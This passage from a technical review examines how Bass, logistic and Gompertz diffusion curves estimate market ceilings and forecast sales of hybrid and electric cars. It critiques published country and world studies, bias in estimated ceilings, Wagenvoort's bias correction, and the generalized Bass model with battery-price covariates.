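Two standard errors on each side of the estimate give a range of 1.74 to 2.10 million for the Bass ceiling and 2.2 to 6.5 million for the Gompertz ceiling. These ranges do not overlap. Each is calculated as if its own curve were the right one, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

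### American hybrids, year by year

The fitted parameters also imply sales for each year, before and after the data end. The table compares these with the recorded sales, in thousands. The second column gives hybrid sales as a percentage of all new vehicles sold to American households.

| Year | Recorded sales | Share | Bass | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9 | 0.1% | 7 | 7 | 2 |
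| 2001 | 20 | 0.2% | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| 2002 | 36 | 0.3% | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| 2003 | 48 | 0.4% | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| 2004 | 84 | 0.7% | 106 | 104 | 120 |
| 2005 | 210 | 1.6% | 182 | 182 | 188 |
| 2006 | 253 | 2.0% | 272 | 274 | 257 |
| 2007 | 352 | 3.0% | 334 | 336 | 315 |
| 2008 | 312 | 3.3% | 324 | 321 | 354 |
| 2009 | | | 249 | 241 | 370 |
| 2010 | | | 159 | 150 | 365 |
| 2011 | | | 91 | 83 | 345 |
| 2012 | | | 48 | 43 | 315 |

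The Gompertz forecast for 2012 is more than seven times the logistic one. On the logistic and Bass curves, hybrid sales had already passed their peak in 2007 and would soon fall almost to zero. On the Gompertz curve, sales were close to a peak in 2009 and would then decline slowly.

Annual sales separate the curves a little better than cumulative sales do. For the annual figures from 2000 to 2008, the same fitted curves have an R-squared of 0.985 for the logistic and 0.963 for the Gompertz. Even on cumulative sales, the Gompertz curve's sum of squared errors is almost four times the logistic's, so the logistic would score clearly better on a criterion such as the AIC.

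But the logistic fits better partly because hybrid sales fell in 2008, when the whole market shrank. Total sales of new vehicles to households fell by 18% that year and hybrid sales by 11%, so the hybrid share rose from 3.0% to 3.3%. If the market had stayed at its 2007 size and hybrids had taken the same 3.3%, about 382,000 would have been sold instead of 312,000, and annual sales would still have been rising. Because these curves depend only on time, a drop in sales caused by a recession affects the fit in the same way as one caused by a market running out of buyers.

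The Gompertz ceiling depends greatly on the last few observations, as an earlier fit to the same market shows. Massiani and Gohs report that Lamberson (2008) used monthly American hybrid data from February 2001 to October 2007. Lamberson's Bass ceiling was 1.6 million, not far from McManus and Senter's 1.9 million, but the Gompertz ceiling was 25.7 million, almost six times their 4.4 million. Lamberson's use of monthly data may explain some of this difference, but McManus and Senter's data also run 14 months longer and include the first fall in annual sales.

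Later estimates for American hybrids suggest that the Bass and logistic ceilings were too low. Massiani and Gohs cite a thesis by Cordill (2012), which used sales from 2000 to 2010 and estimated a ceiling of 2.9 million for the Toyota Prius alone. Massiani and Gohs also fitted a curve to Toyota's hybrid sales in North America up to 2013 and got a ceiling of 5.0 million. Those sales come from one manufacturer, but they include plug-in hybrids and sales outside the United States. Both of these ceilings are also fitted, so they have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. Sales did fall for a time, as the Bass and logistic curves implied. Another thesis cited by Massiani and Gohs, which used data up to August 2011, found that American sales of alternative-fuel vehicles had peaked in 2007.

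McManus and Senter mainly wanted to forecast sales of plug-in hybrids, which were not yet on the market. They assumed that plug-in hybrids would arrive in 2010 and then follow the path that ordinary hybrids had followed from 2000. Their forecasts therefore used the hybrid ceilings of 1.9 million for the Bass and logistic curves and 4.4 million for the Gompertz. Annual sales would peak at between 340,000 and 370,000, roughly eight to ten years after launch. If the 2008 recession had distorted the hybrid ceilings, the plug-in forecasts were distorted in the same way.

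McManus and Senter concluded that the weaknesses of curves with a fixed ceiling outweighed their strengths, and pointed out that even 4.4 million cars would make little difference in a country with more than 200 million vehicles. They preferred a model of how households consider and choose cars. Its forecasts for plug-in hybrid sales in 2025 ranged from 84,000 if the cars cost $10,000 more than conventional ones to 1.9 million if they cost $2,500 more.

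### Why early sales reveal so little about the ceiling

On a logistic curve, relative growth is $r(1-F)$, where $F$ is the share of the ceiling already reached. A market at 5% of its ceiling therefore grows at $0.95r$. If the true ceiling is twice as high, the market is at only 2.5% of it and grows at $0.975r$. With $r$ at 33% a year, the two growth rates are 31.4% and 32.2%. To tell the ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to measure underlying growth to within less than a percentage point, in markets where the end of a subsidy can cut sales by a quarter or more.

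Several combinations of parameters therefore fit early data about equally well. Wagenvoort calculates the squared errors for many combinations of ceiling and inflection date, using a simulated series that has reached about 10% of its ceiling. A higher ceiling with a later inflection date fits almost as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one, and this holds over a wide range of values. When the series has reached about 75% of its ceiling, the fit is clearly best near the true values.

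Monthly sales data give twelve times as many observations as annual data, but they cover the same part of the curve. In Wagenvoort's simulations, extra observations early in diffusion make the estimates less scattered but don't solve the problem, because the data still don't include the slowdown near the ceiling.

There is a mathematical limit even under ideal conditions. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, studied a version of the Bass model in which the timing of individual purchases is random and there is no other noise. They proved that, for any unbiased estimate of the ceiling (one that is correct on average), the expected squared error as a proportion of the true squared value is at least of the order of

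$$\frac{M^2}{m^3}$$

where $m$ is the number of buyers so far. This becomes small only when $m$ is well above $M^{2/3}$. If imitation drives most adoption, a market reaches that number about two-thirds of the way from launch to peak sales. The limit applies to every method that gives unbiased estimates, including those that search the parameters more thoroughly. The imitation rate is much easier to learn, and Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in data on products sold by Amazon.

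Electric cars passed this threshold long ago in the larger markets. For a ceiling of 50 million cars, $M^{2/3}$ is about 136,000, less than 0.3% of the ceiling, and Germany already has two million BEVs. But the theorem assumes that buyers act at random around a fixed curve, with no recessions, subsidies or new models. These affect many buyers at once, so their effects do not average out as the market grows, and the ceiling should take much longer to learn than the theorem implies.

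*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early adoption data for home solar panels by nonlinear least squares and used it to forecast later quarters. The forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 47%, compared with 16% for a model of individual households' decisions. The paper attributes the Bass curve's poor result to the early stage of the market, when adoption had not yet formed an S-shape.

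### Estimates that drift as sales accumulate

Bass model parameters estimated from a few years of sales tend to shift in a consistent direction as later data are added. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) added observations one at a time to data on twelve innovations. On average, a 10% increase in cumulative adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, lowered $q$ by about 10% and raised $p$ by about 15%.

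World cumulative sales of electric cars almost doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the average pattern for the twelve innovations held over a doubling, refitting the curve after those two years would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40% and cut the estimate of $q$ by more than half. The innovations varied, so these figures only indicate how large the changes can be.

Part of the drift could come from real changes, since growing populations and falling prices can each raise the number of eventual buyers. To check whether such changes explained all of the drift, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model with a constant ceiling. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In realistic conditions, nonlinear least squares could put the ceiling 20% too low, $p$ 20% too low and $q$ 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the series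 shorter or the last observation further below the ceiling.

They attribute this to ill-conditioning, meaning the data are not rich enough to determine all the parameters separately. The low ceiling and high $q$ go together because a fast-spreading product with few eventual buyers can match the early sales of a slower one with many. The fitted ceiling is often close to the number of buyers already recorded. For German cars running on liquefied petroleum gas, Massiani and Gohs report an estimated ceiling of 75,566, barely above the roughly 71,500 new cars registered since 2005, although about 500,000 such cars were already on the road.

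The estimated ceiling can fall as well as rise as a series gets longer. Bemmaor and Lee, in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, give Bass estimates for twelve series as observations are added. For CT scanners, the ceiling rose from 30% to 41% of possible users as the series grew from 11 to 18 half-yearly observations, and $q$ fell from 0.62 to 0.37. For ultrasound equipment, the ceiling fell from 100% to 80% as the series grew from 11 to 14 years, and $q$ rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

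According to Bemmaor and Lee, the direction in which the estimates drift depends on whether the true adoption curve is more lopsided than a Bass curve or lopsided in the other direction. The early estimates in the home solar study also erred in a different direction from those in previous work. A forecaster who knows that a fitted ceiling is probably wrong therefore cannot always tell whether it is too high or too low.

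A more flexible curve makes the drift in the estimates worse. Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the Bass model for six innovations and found that the estimates changed more. Bemmaor and Lee found the same with the gamma/shifted Gompertz curve, in some cases even when they had used that curve to generate the data. Extra parameters can correct the shape of a curve, but they have to be estimated from the same few observations.

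### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort measures the bias for logistic curves at different stages of adoption. The main simulations use 50 annual observations, with a growth rate $r$ of 0.3 and random noise of about 10% in the early years. Most electric vehicle series are much shorter and noisier.

When the simulated series end at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate is 40% of that ceiling, and half of the estimates lie between 20% and 55%. The true inflection point is ten years away, but the median estimate is seven. Forecasts stay close to the true curve until adoption reaches about 20% of the ceiling, then fall below the curve. The bias lasts until the data cover 30 to 40% of the curve. It also appears with other kinds of noise and with Gompertz curves, where it disappears sooner.

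The result depends heavily on the fitting method. Those estimates come from the regression on transformed data described earlier, which suits the noise in the simulations. Ordinary nonlinear least squares on the untransformed data gives a median ceiling closer to the true value, at about 70% of it, but the middle half of the estimates runs from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Most of these forecasts are too low, but their average is far too high.

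Wagenvoort's correction relies on the fact that estimates of the growth rate and the noise are nearly unbiased even when the ceiling is badly wrong. It works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data to estimate the ceiling, growth rate, inflection date and noise.
2. Simulate many series with the estimated growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and end them at different stages of adoption.
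3. Fit a curve to each simulated series. For each stage, calculate the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one.
4. Find the stage at which the simulated series resemble the real one. The measure of resemblance is the time between the last observation and the estimated inflection point.
5. Divide the real series' estimated ceiling by the average ratio for that stage, then estimate the other parameters again with the corrected ceiling.

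If the first estimate of the ceiling is 20 million cars and estimates from simulated data at the matching stage average 40% of the true ceiling, the corrected ceiling is 50 million. The simulations can use any ceiling because the noise is proportional, so multiplying the data and the ceiling by ten leaves the transformed data unchanged. The method does not work if the noise is a fixed number of vehicles, because the same noise matters less in a larger market.

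The correction works well with the main settings. For series that end at 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate is about right, and the middle half of the estimates lie between 60% and 125% of the true value. The correction is much less effective with twice the noise. For series that end between 1% and 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate is then 30% to 80% of the true ceiling, compared with 20% to 50% before correction.

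Wagenvoort also applies the method to world electric vehicle data from 2010 to 2024. In the corrected curves, electric vehicles reach about 70% of sales and more than 25% of the fleet in 2030, compared with 65% and 22% in the IEA's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions.

This application is much weaker evidence than the simulations. Each series has only 15 observations, and the estimated noise is 0.42 for the sales share and 0.36 for the fleet share, about four times the simulations' main setting. The closest simulations have 20 observations and noise of 0.5. In those, the median estimated ceiling is too high at every stage, even when the data cover 95% of the curve, so raising it would increase the error. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the method's validity for these series is hard to determine and presents the projections as illustrations.

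Sales since 2024 make the 70% figure look optimistic. The sales share rose by about five percentage points in 2025. Even if it rises to the 29% that the IEA expects for 2026, it would then have to grow by about ten points a year to reach 70% by 2030.

### Assuming the ceiling instead

A forecaster can take the ceiling from another source, such as the size of the car fleet or a survey of buyers, instead of estimating it from sales. Massiani and Gohs tested how this affects the other Bass parameters by fitting the curve to German electric car registrations with assumed ceilings from 100,000 to 20 million cars.

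| Assumed ceiling | $p$ (annual data) | $q$ (annual data) | $p \times$ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.000253 | 1.010 | 127 |
| 1 million | 0.000128 | 1.004 | 128 |
| 5 million | 0.000026 | 1.000 | 130 |
| 10 million | 0.000013 | 0.999 | 130 |
| 20 million | 0.0000065 | 0.999 | 130 |

Doubling the ceiling halves $p$ and leaves $q$ almost unchanged. While adoption is low, annual sales are roughly $pM + qN$, so the data determine $q$ and the product $pM$ (about 130 cars a year here, as the last column shows), but not $p$ and $M$ separately. A $q$ near 1 means that cumulative registrations were doubling every year, although Massiani and Gohs consider it unreasonable as a Bass parameter.

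A value of $p$ therefore has no meaning without its ceiling, but forecasters often borrow $p$ and $q$ from other studies. Massiani and Gohs found published values for cars ranging from 0.00004 to 0.09 for $p$ and from 0.09 to 1.45 for $q$. Some authors had taken their values from earlier papers that gave little justification for them, or from sources that Massiani and Gohs could not trace. One study of electric cars used a $p$ of at least 0.01. With a ceiling of 10 million, that would mean at least 100,000 independent purchases in the first year, whereas the German data imply about 130.

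Massiani and Gohs recommend estimating $q$ with an assumed ceiling, since $q$ is fairly stable, and then finding the $p$ that matches. This gives a usable curve, but the long-term forecast still depends mostly on the assumed ceiling. With their monthly estimates, a ceiling of 1 million cars puts peak sales about 12 years after launch, at roughly 140,000 cars a year. A ceiling of 20 million puts the peak about 18 years after launch, at 2.8 million a year, close to the size of the entire German market for new cars.

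Bayesian estimation is a compromise between assuming a parameter and estimating it freely. The forecaster starts with a range of plausible values, perhaps from similar products, and uses the sales data to narrow it. Langrené and colleagues report that researchers have used this approach for environmentally friendly technologies with little early data. But when the data contain almost no information about the ceiling, the final range will be close to the starting one.

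## Which curve fits best in published studies of countries and the world market

Most published comparisons rest on in-sample fit. Researchers fit two or more curves to data for one country or the world, calculate the error of each, and forecast with the curve that has the smallest error. The errors often differ only slightly, and which curve fits best can depend less on its shape than on how the researchers handle the ceiling and the first few observations.

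### Ceilings estimated from the sales record

In *Macro Study of Global Electric Vehicle Expansion*, Dhakal and Min (2021) fitted Bass and logistic curves to 14 annual observations of the cumulative number of BEVs in the world, which rose from 1,890 in 2005 to 3.29 million in 2018. They used nonlinear least squares and estimated the ceiling along with the other parameters. The estimated ceiling was 40.7 million cars for the Bass curve and 36.1 million for the logistic.

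The researchers preferred the Bass curve because its residual standard error, a measure close to the RMSE, was 24,180 cars, less than 3% below the logistic curve's 24,840. Both curves have three parameters, so their AIC penalties are equal, and on these figures the Bass curve's AIC is only 0.8 better. The data also provide little information about the ceiling, since they end at about 8% of it.

The Bass forecast was 5.3 million cumulative sales by the end of 2019 and 40.0 million by the end of 2030, with annual sales peaking at 5.4 million in 2023. The fitted logistic parameters imply 35.6 million by 2030, about a tenth less.

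Sales have since passed both ceilings. Cumulative sales of BEVs and PHEVs reached about 82 million at the end of 2025, and the IEA puts the BEV share of that year's electric car sales at 65%. If the share was similar in earlier years, cumulative BEV sales were about 53 million. The Bass forecast for the same date was 32.2 million. It also implied sales of 4.2 million in 2025, about a third of the 12.7 million that Fraunhofer ISI counted.

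The forecast was slightly too high at first and too low only later. It gave 12.5 million BEVs for the end of 2021, when there were about 11 million. A fitted curve would produce this pattern of errors if its ceiling were too low and its $q$ too high, the combination that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in their simulations.

Dhakal and Min also used the ceiling to sort buyers into Rogers's categories, so everyone who adopts after 2026 counts as a laggard. They divided the forecast number of cars by four to get their estimate of about 10 million public charging points by 2030. Both results depend on a ceiling that the market passed within seven years of the last observation.

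A similar problem arose in Italy, despite a longer series with many more observations. In *The slow lane*, Bonacina, Demir and colleagues (2024) fitted the same two curves to monthly registrations of new BEVs from December 2011 to May 2024 (150 observations), again estimating the ceilings by nonlinear least squares.

| Measure | Bass | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 311,970 | 312,013 |
| R-squared | 0.9982 | 0.9976 |
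| Mean absolute deviation, cars a month | 590.5 | 590.3 |
| MAPE | 283% | 276% |

Bonacina and colleagues judged the logistic curve slightly better on the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), although the Bass curve has the higher R-squared. The MAD is the average size of the errors, measured in cars.

The two fitted curves are almost identical. The Bass estimates are $p = 0.0000053$ and $q = 0.074$ a month, so $p/q$ is 0.00007. This Bass curve is therefore a logistic shifted down by less than 0.01% of its ceiling (see the substitution in the section on the equations). Sales peak in month 129, August 2022, on both curves. The logistic's growth parameter, printed as 13.5, appears to be a time constant in months. Its reciprocal is 0.074, the same as the Bass $q$.

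The error measures are also hard to interpret. The reported R-squared values are too high for monthly registrations and probably describe cumulative ones. Monthly registrations have a standard deviation of 2,371, so with an average miss of 590 cars, R-squared could not exceed 0.94. The MAPE is so large partly because the formula divides each miss by the forecast instead of the true value. The Bass curve gives fewer than two cars for the first month, and every recorded month had at least eight, so the earliest errors reach several hundred percent.

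Bonacina and colleagues say that their $p$ and $q$ are lower than those in the literature and suggest competition from other types of car as a reason. The low $q$ may simply reflect the unit of time, since a monthly $q$ of 0.074 is about 0.89 a year, in the upper part of the range that Massiani and Gohs found in published studies.

The ceiling matters much more for the forecast. Italians had registered about 264,000 BEVs by May 2024, 85% of the estimated ceiling of 312,000. The curves implied that, if nothing changed, nearly everyone willing to buy one of the existing models would have done so by 2030. After allowing for repeat purchases and the resale of used cars, Bonacina and colleagues forecast between 600,000 and 750,000 BEVs on Italian roads in 2030, compared with the government's target of 4.3 million.

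One month later, registrations reached a record 13,415. The fitted curves imply about 3,200 for that month, and only about 48,000 more buyers before the market was exhausted. Bonacina and colleagues attribute the record more to orders that had built up for a delayed subsidy than to a lasting change in the market. That is plausible for a single month, but the IEA reports that Italian sales of BEVs and PHEVs together rose by 65% in 2025, with the help of purchase subsidies. A curve fitted to a period of weak sales cannot show whether sales are weak because few buyers remain or because buyers are waiting for a subsidy.

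Bonacina and colleagues also tried fixed ceilings on the number of buyers and concluded that more than 4 million would be implausible. The printed estimates do not support this. With a ceiling of 500,000, the estimated $p$ is 0.099 a month, which implies about 49,000 sales in the first month, but the highest monthly total in the series was 8,496.

In a more optimistic scenario, they assumed that BEV models launched from 2023 would follow the path of hybrids without a plug. The estimated ceiling for those hybrids was 5.4 million on the logistic curve and 5.6 million on the Bass curve. Under this scenario, 1.2 to 1.4 million BEVs would be on the road in 2030. For the hybrids, the Bass curve fitted much better than the logistic by MAPE (16% against 45%) but worse by MAD.

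### Ceilings fixed in advance

Fixing the ceiling removes the least certain parameter, but the comparison can then depend on how each curve treats the first observations. *A Comparative Modeling Framework for Forecasting Distributed Energy Resource Adoption* (Ma, Værbak and Jørgensen, 2025) compares four logistic and two Bass methods, fitted to annual Danish data from 2011 to 2024. It measures adoption as BEVs per household and assumes that every household will eventually have one.

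Three of the six methods extend the past trend:

- The first logistic method takes the growth rate from an exponential regression.
- The second logistic method finds the growth rate that minimises the squared errors.
- The first Bass method chooses $p$ and $q$ to minimise the squared errors.

The other three methods use Denmark's target of one million electric cars in 2030, equivalent to 35.3% of households. Two logistic methods find the growth rate that would reach the target, starting either from the first observation or from 2024. The second Bass method adds the target to the data as an extra observation. All three show what growth the target requires, so they are not comparable with the others as forecasts.

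Ma and colleagues also applied the methods to heat pumps and rooftop solar panels. The table gives the sum of squared errors for the three trend methods, in millionths.

| Technology | Exponential regression | Logistic, least squares | Bass, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 19.4 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Heat pumps | 264 | 52 | 254 |
| Solar panels | 45 | 41 | 3,162 |

The Bass curve fits electric cars best, and the logistic curve fits the other two best. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that electric car buyers influence one another more strongly. But the rules for the first observation could explain all three results.

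For electric cars, the logistic curve had to pass through the first observation, 0.0048% of households (roughly 130 cars), so only its growth rate was free. The Bass curve had two free parameters, which allowed its early level to vary too. Its AIC is about 7 lower than the logistic's, even with the penalty for the extra parameter, so the added freedom clearly improved the fit. But the fitted $p/q$ is only 0.0027%, so the Bass curve is again almost exactly a logistic, this time starting at 0.0027% of households. A logistic curve with a free starting level would have fitted about as well.

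The Bass curve was at a disadvantage for heat pumps and solar panels because it had to start from zero in the first year of data. About 0.75% of Danish households already had a heat pump that year. The squared error from this observation is 56 millionths, more than the logistic curve's total squared error for all years. For solar panels, the starting share was 3.3%, and the first observation accounts for about a third of the Bass curve's total error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the zero start as a limitation.

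The printed parameters imply that 61% of Danish households would have an electric car in 2030 on the logistic curve and 67% on the Bass curve. Both forecasts are far above the target, which would require a growth rate of 0.37 a year from 2024, compared with 0.55 in the logistic fit to past data.

Jung, Schröder and Timme (2023), in *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars*, fitted the curves with a fixed ceiling to data for 16 European countries and the United States, and to totals for Europe and the world. The data are the number of BEVs on the road at the start of each year from 2011 to 2022, which gives 12 observations for most countries and fewer for Finland, Greece and Poland. They set each country's ceiling at the size of its car fleet, which they held constant at its 2020 level for nearly all countries.

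The study compared the Bass and logistic curves with plain exponential growth, which has no ceiling. The Bass curve had the lowest RMSE in eight countries, the exponential in six and the logistic in two. In Greece, the exponential and the logistic tied. The table gives the RMSE in thousands of cars for six of the countries, and the year in which BEVs reach half of the fleet under each S-shaped curve.

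| Country | Exponential | Logistic | Bass | Half of fleet, logistic | Half of fleet, Bass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 80.1 | 79.6 | 14.4 | 2029 | 2034 |
| United States | 363.8 | 361.2 | 118.9 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Norway | 60.7 | 50.2 | 22.2 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Germany | 31.2 | 31.0 | 56.3 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Denmark | 4.56 | 4.56 | 6.99 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Italy | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 2036 | 2036 |

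Jung and colleagues say the Bass model consistently fits best, but in Germany and Denmark it has a higher RMSE than the logistic. This may be because they fitted the curves on one scale and reported the errors on another. They minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the number of cars, so a 10% miss in 2011 counted as much as a 10% miss in 2022. The Bass curve has one more free parameter than the logistic and can imitate it closely, so it should fit the logarithms at least about as well. The RMSE measures misses in cars, and almost all the cars came in the last few years, so it depends mostly on the fit in those years.

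The Bass curve's much better fit in France and the United States also comes from the early years. Electric fleets there grew very fast from 2011 to 2013 and more slowly afterwards. A Bass curve that starts around the end of 2010 can follow that slowdown because much of its early growth comes from independent purchases, which $p$ represents. A logistic curve far below its ceiling grows at an almost constant percentage rate, so it fits these data badly.

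In Finland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Britain, the estimated $p$ is so small that the Bass and logistic curves reach half of the fleet in the same year. The exponential curve has the lowest RMSE in all five countries, at most 8% below that of the Bass curve. Exponential growth cannot continue past the size of the fleet, so these results only show that the data stopped long before that ceiling affected growth.

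The forecasts have already proved too high in some countries. The three curves predicted that BEVs would make up half of Norway's fleet in 2024 or 2025, but the IEA estimates that BEVs and PHEVs together made up only a little over a third at the end of 2025. For Germany at the start of 2026, the fitted parameters imply about 7.2 million BEVs on the logistic curve and 3.4 million on the Bass curve, but only 2.03 million were registered. The logistic curve had a lower in-sample error for Germany than the Bass curve, but a much larger forecast error.

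For Italy, by contrast, the logistic curve implies about 177,000 BEVs at the end of 2023, fewer than the 220,000 that Bonacina and colleagues report. Setting the ceiling at the whole fleet therefore does not always make short-term forecasts too high. When adoption is still far below the ceiling, the estimated growth rate affects the forecast more than the ceiling does.

A curve with a fleet ceiling can still imply more annual sales than the car market allows. Jung and colleagues compared the highest annual BEV sales implied by each country's Bass curve with that country's best year for all car sales. The implied peak was 616% of the best year in Poland and between 97% and 222% in the other countries. For Germany, the Bass curve implies a peak of about 5.9 million BEVs a year, but total new car registrations have not exceeded about 3.6 million in any year since 2018. Jung and colleagues estimate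 that the limit on annual car sales would delay the date when BEVs make up half of the fleet by only about a year in most countries. The estimate assumes that BEV fleets keep doubling about every 15 months until the limit takes effect.

### Morocco and Turkey

In *Diffusion models for predicting electric vehicles market in Morocco*, Ayyadi and Maaroufi (2018) compared all three curves for a country where the electric vehicle market had barely begun, using R-squared and MAPE to choose the best. They forecast that sales would peak after 14 years, and found in a separate model that cheaper batteries would speed up adoption.

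Sales since then have been too low to test the date of the peak. The research company BMI expected Moroccan sales of electric passenger cars to grow by 80.4% to 5,311 in 2025, according to Morocco World News, which implies about 2,900 in 2024. These are BMI's estimates, not official registrations. BMI expected 7,237 sales in 2026, and 57,258 in 2034 according to *Tesla, BYD, Neo*, an article on the Moroccan market. If the 14 years began in 2018, sales would peak in 2032, two years before the end of BMI's forecast. BMI expects a much larger market in 2034 than today, but that is also a forecast, so the disagreement is not evidence against the curve.

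The small size of the market is a more basic problem. All of Africa bought only around 4,000 electric cars in 2023 and nearly 25,000 in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026*. Moroccan sales data up to 2018 could hardly have been enough to estimate when sales would peak, however high the R-squared.

Alatawneh and Ghunaim (2024), in *Towards vehicle electrification*, used a Gompertz curve to forecast BEV ownership in Turkey year by year. They concluded that the arrival of BEVs would delay the saturation of the Turkish car market by about 15 years, to around 2095. They did not compare the Gompertz curve with the Bass or logistic curves.

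The late date is consistent with the shape of a Gompertz curve, which takes much longer to approach its ceiling than to reach its inflection point. It also reflects the choice to forecast ownership per person. Car ownership in Turkey is still rising, and it can keep growing long after most new cars are electric.

*Electric Vehicle (EV) Market Penetration in Countries with Rising Motorization Rates* uses a Gompertz curve linked to national income to estimate car ownership in Turkey, multiplies the result by population, and then uses a logistic curve for the electric part of the fleet. The two curves are not alternatives here, because each describes a different series.

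Electric car sales in Turkey departed quickly from their earlier trend after 2022, and a curve fitted to annual data up to that year could not have reflected the change. The IEA reports that the electric share of new car sales rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025, when electric car sales reached nearly 240,000. The share rose partly because the registration tax was 10% on BEVs, compared with 45% to 80% on conventional cars. When the government raised the tax on some electric models in July 2025, sales dipped for a few months before recovering.

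### Why the best curve differs between countries

In the broadest comparison, *Comparative assessment and selection of electric vehicle diffusion models* (2021), Kumar, Guha and Chakraborty fitted Gompertz, logistic, Bass and generalized Bass models to electric vehicle sales in 20 countries from 2011 to 2018. They grouped the countries by the model that fitted best on MAPE and MAD. The generalized Bass model also used information on other drivers, such as charging infrastructure, that the other three models lacked.

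The table sets their result beside those for the world, Italy, Denmark and the 17 countries.

| Study | Series | Observations | Ceiling | Criterion | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and Min | World BEVs, 2005–2018 | 14 | Estimated | Residual standard error | Bass, by less than 3% |
| Bonacina and colleagues | Italian BEV registrations, 2011–2024 | 150 (monthly) | Estimated | R-squared, MAD, MAPE | Bass on R-squared, logistic on the others |
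| Ma and colleagues | BEVs per Danish household, 2011–2024 | 14 | All households | Sum of squared errors | Bass |
| Jung and colleagues | BEVs on the road in 17 countries, 2011–2022 | 12 for most countries | Car fleet | RMSE | Bass in 8, exponential in 6, logistic in 2, one tie |
| Kumar and colleagues | Sales in 20 countries, 2011–2018 | 8 per country if annual | – | MAPE, MAD | Differs between countries |

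The best-fitting curve may differ between countries because electric cars spread differently in each. Imitation may be stronger in some countries, and incomes, charging networks and taxes differ. The early surge in France and the United States was real and large enough to affect which curve fitted best.

Noise could also divide the countries into groups, because eight annual observations are very few for a curve with three parameters and the curves nearly coincide in the early years of adoption. If all four models were equally good in every country and chance alone determined which had the lowest error, the 20 countries would split into groups of about five. The chance of the same model fitting best in all 20 would be less than one in 200 billion. Finding several groups is therefore no evidence that the countries differ. A researcher would have to show that the groups persist when the data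 change, for instance by leaving out one year at a time and refitting the curves, or by fitting them to simulated series with the same amount of noise.

Two of the studies cover Denmark, and they disagree about the Bass curve. Ma and colleagues found that it fitted best, with about half the logistic's squared error. Jung and colleagues found that it fitted worst, with an RMSE about 50% higher than those of the logistic and the exponential. Differences between countries cannot explain this disagreement, and the two teams' ceilings were almost the same, at about 2.8 million households and 2.7 million cars. The teams did use slightly different years, treat the first observations differently, and fit the curves on different scales.

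The forecasts for Italy differ mainly in their ceilings. Bonacina and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 312,000 buyers, equal to less than 1% of the cars on Italian roads, and put the peak in 2022. Jung and colleagues set it at 39.7 million cars, more than 100 times as many, so their S-shaped curves peak in 2036. When growth slows after a few years, an estimated ceiling tends to fall towards the number of buyers so far. If the ceiling is fixed, the other parameters have to account for the slowdown, for example through a lower $q$ or a higher $p$. Either change can alter which curve fits best.

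Two studies can also agree on the best curve and make very different forecasts. Dhakal and Min found that the Bass curve had the lowest error for the world total, and so did Jung and colleagues. Dhakal and Min's curve gives 40 million BEVs by 2030. In their preprint, Jung and colleagues report that their curve puts BEVs at 31% of the world's cars in 2030, or about 366 million with their fleet size, when the IEA was projecting 15%. Jung and colleagues had three more years of data, but most of the ninefold gap comes from the ceiling on Dhakal and Min's curve, which could never exceed 40.7 million.

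Comparisons of in-sample fit cannot separate these causes, because each country has only one short sales history and each study usually applies only one set of rules to it. Using the same ceiling, starting rule and measure of error for every country would remove the differences caused by the method, but real differences between countries would still be mixed with noise. Separating the two would require repeated tests on later data, or measurements of the prices and policies that changed sales.

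## Battery prices and other covariates

Battery packs cost about 93% less in 2025 than in 2010, but a curve that depends only on time does not include this change. A forecaster can add battery prices, or any other measured driver of sales, as a covariate. The usual way is to use the generalized Bass model, which Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994) set out in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*.

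### How prices enter the equation

The model multiplies the Bass adoption rate by a function of the covariates, $x(t)$:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p+qF)(1-F)\,x(t)$$

When $x$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bass equation. When $x$ is 1.2, people adopt 20% faster than they otherwise would at the same level of adoption. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, build $x$ from percentage changes in the price $P$ and in advertising $A$:

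$$x(t) = 1 + \beta_P\,\frac{P_t-P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}} + \beta_A \max\left(0,\ \frac{A_t-A_{t-1}}{A_{t-1}}\right)$$

The price coefficient $\beta_P$ is normally negative, so a price cut raises $x$. If it is −2, a 10% cut raises $x$ to 1.2 for that year. The advertising term cannot fall below zero, so more advertising speeds up adoption but a cut does not slow it. Forecasters of electric vehicle sales usually replace advertising with other drivers, such as fuel costs or charging stations.

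In this form, covariates change the speed of adoption but not the ceiling. The factor $1-F$ still brings adoption to a halt at the same number of buyers, however cheap the product becomes. The solution is the ordinary Bass curve read off a clock that runs at speed $x$. If price is the only covariate and changes continuously, the clock shows

$$X(t) = t + \beta_P \ln\frac{P(t)}{P(0)}$$

With a price coefficient of −2, halving the price brings adoption forward by $2\ln 2$, or 1.4 years. The total shift is the same whether the price halves in one year or in ten.

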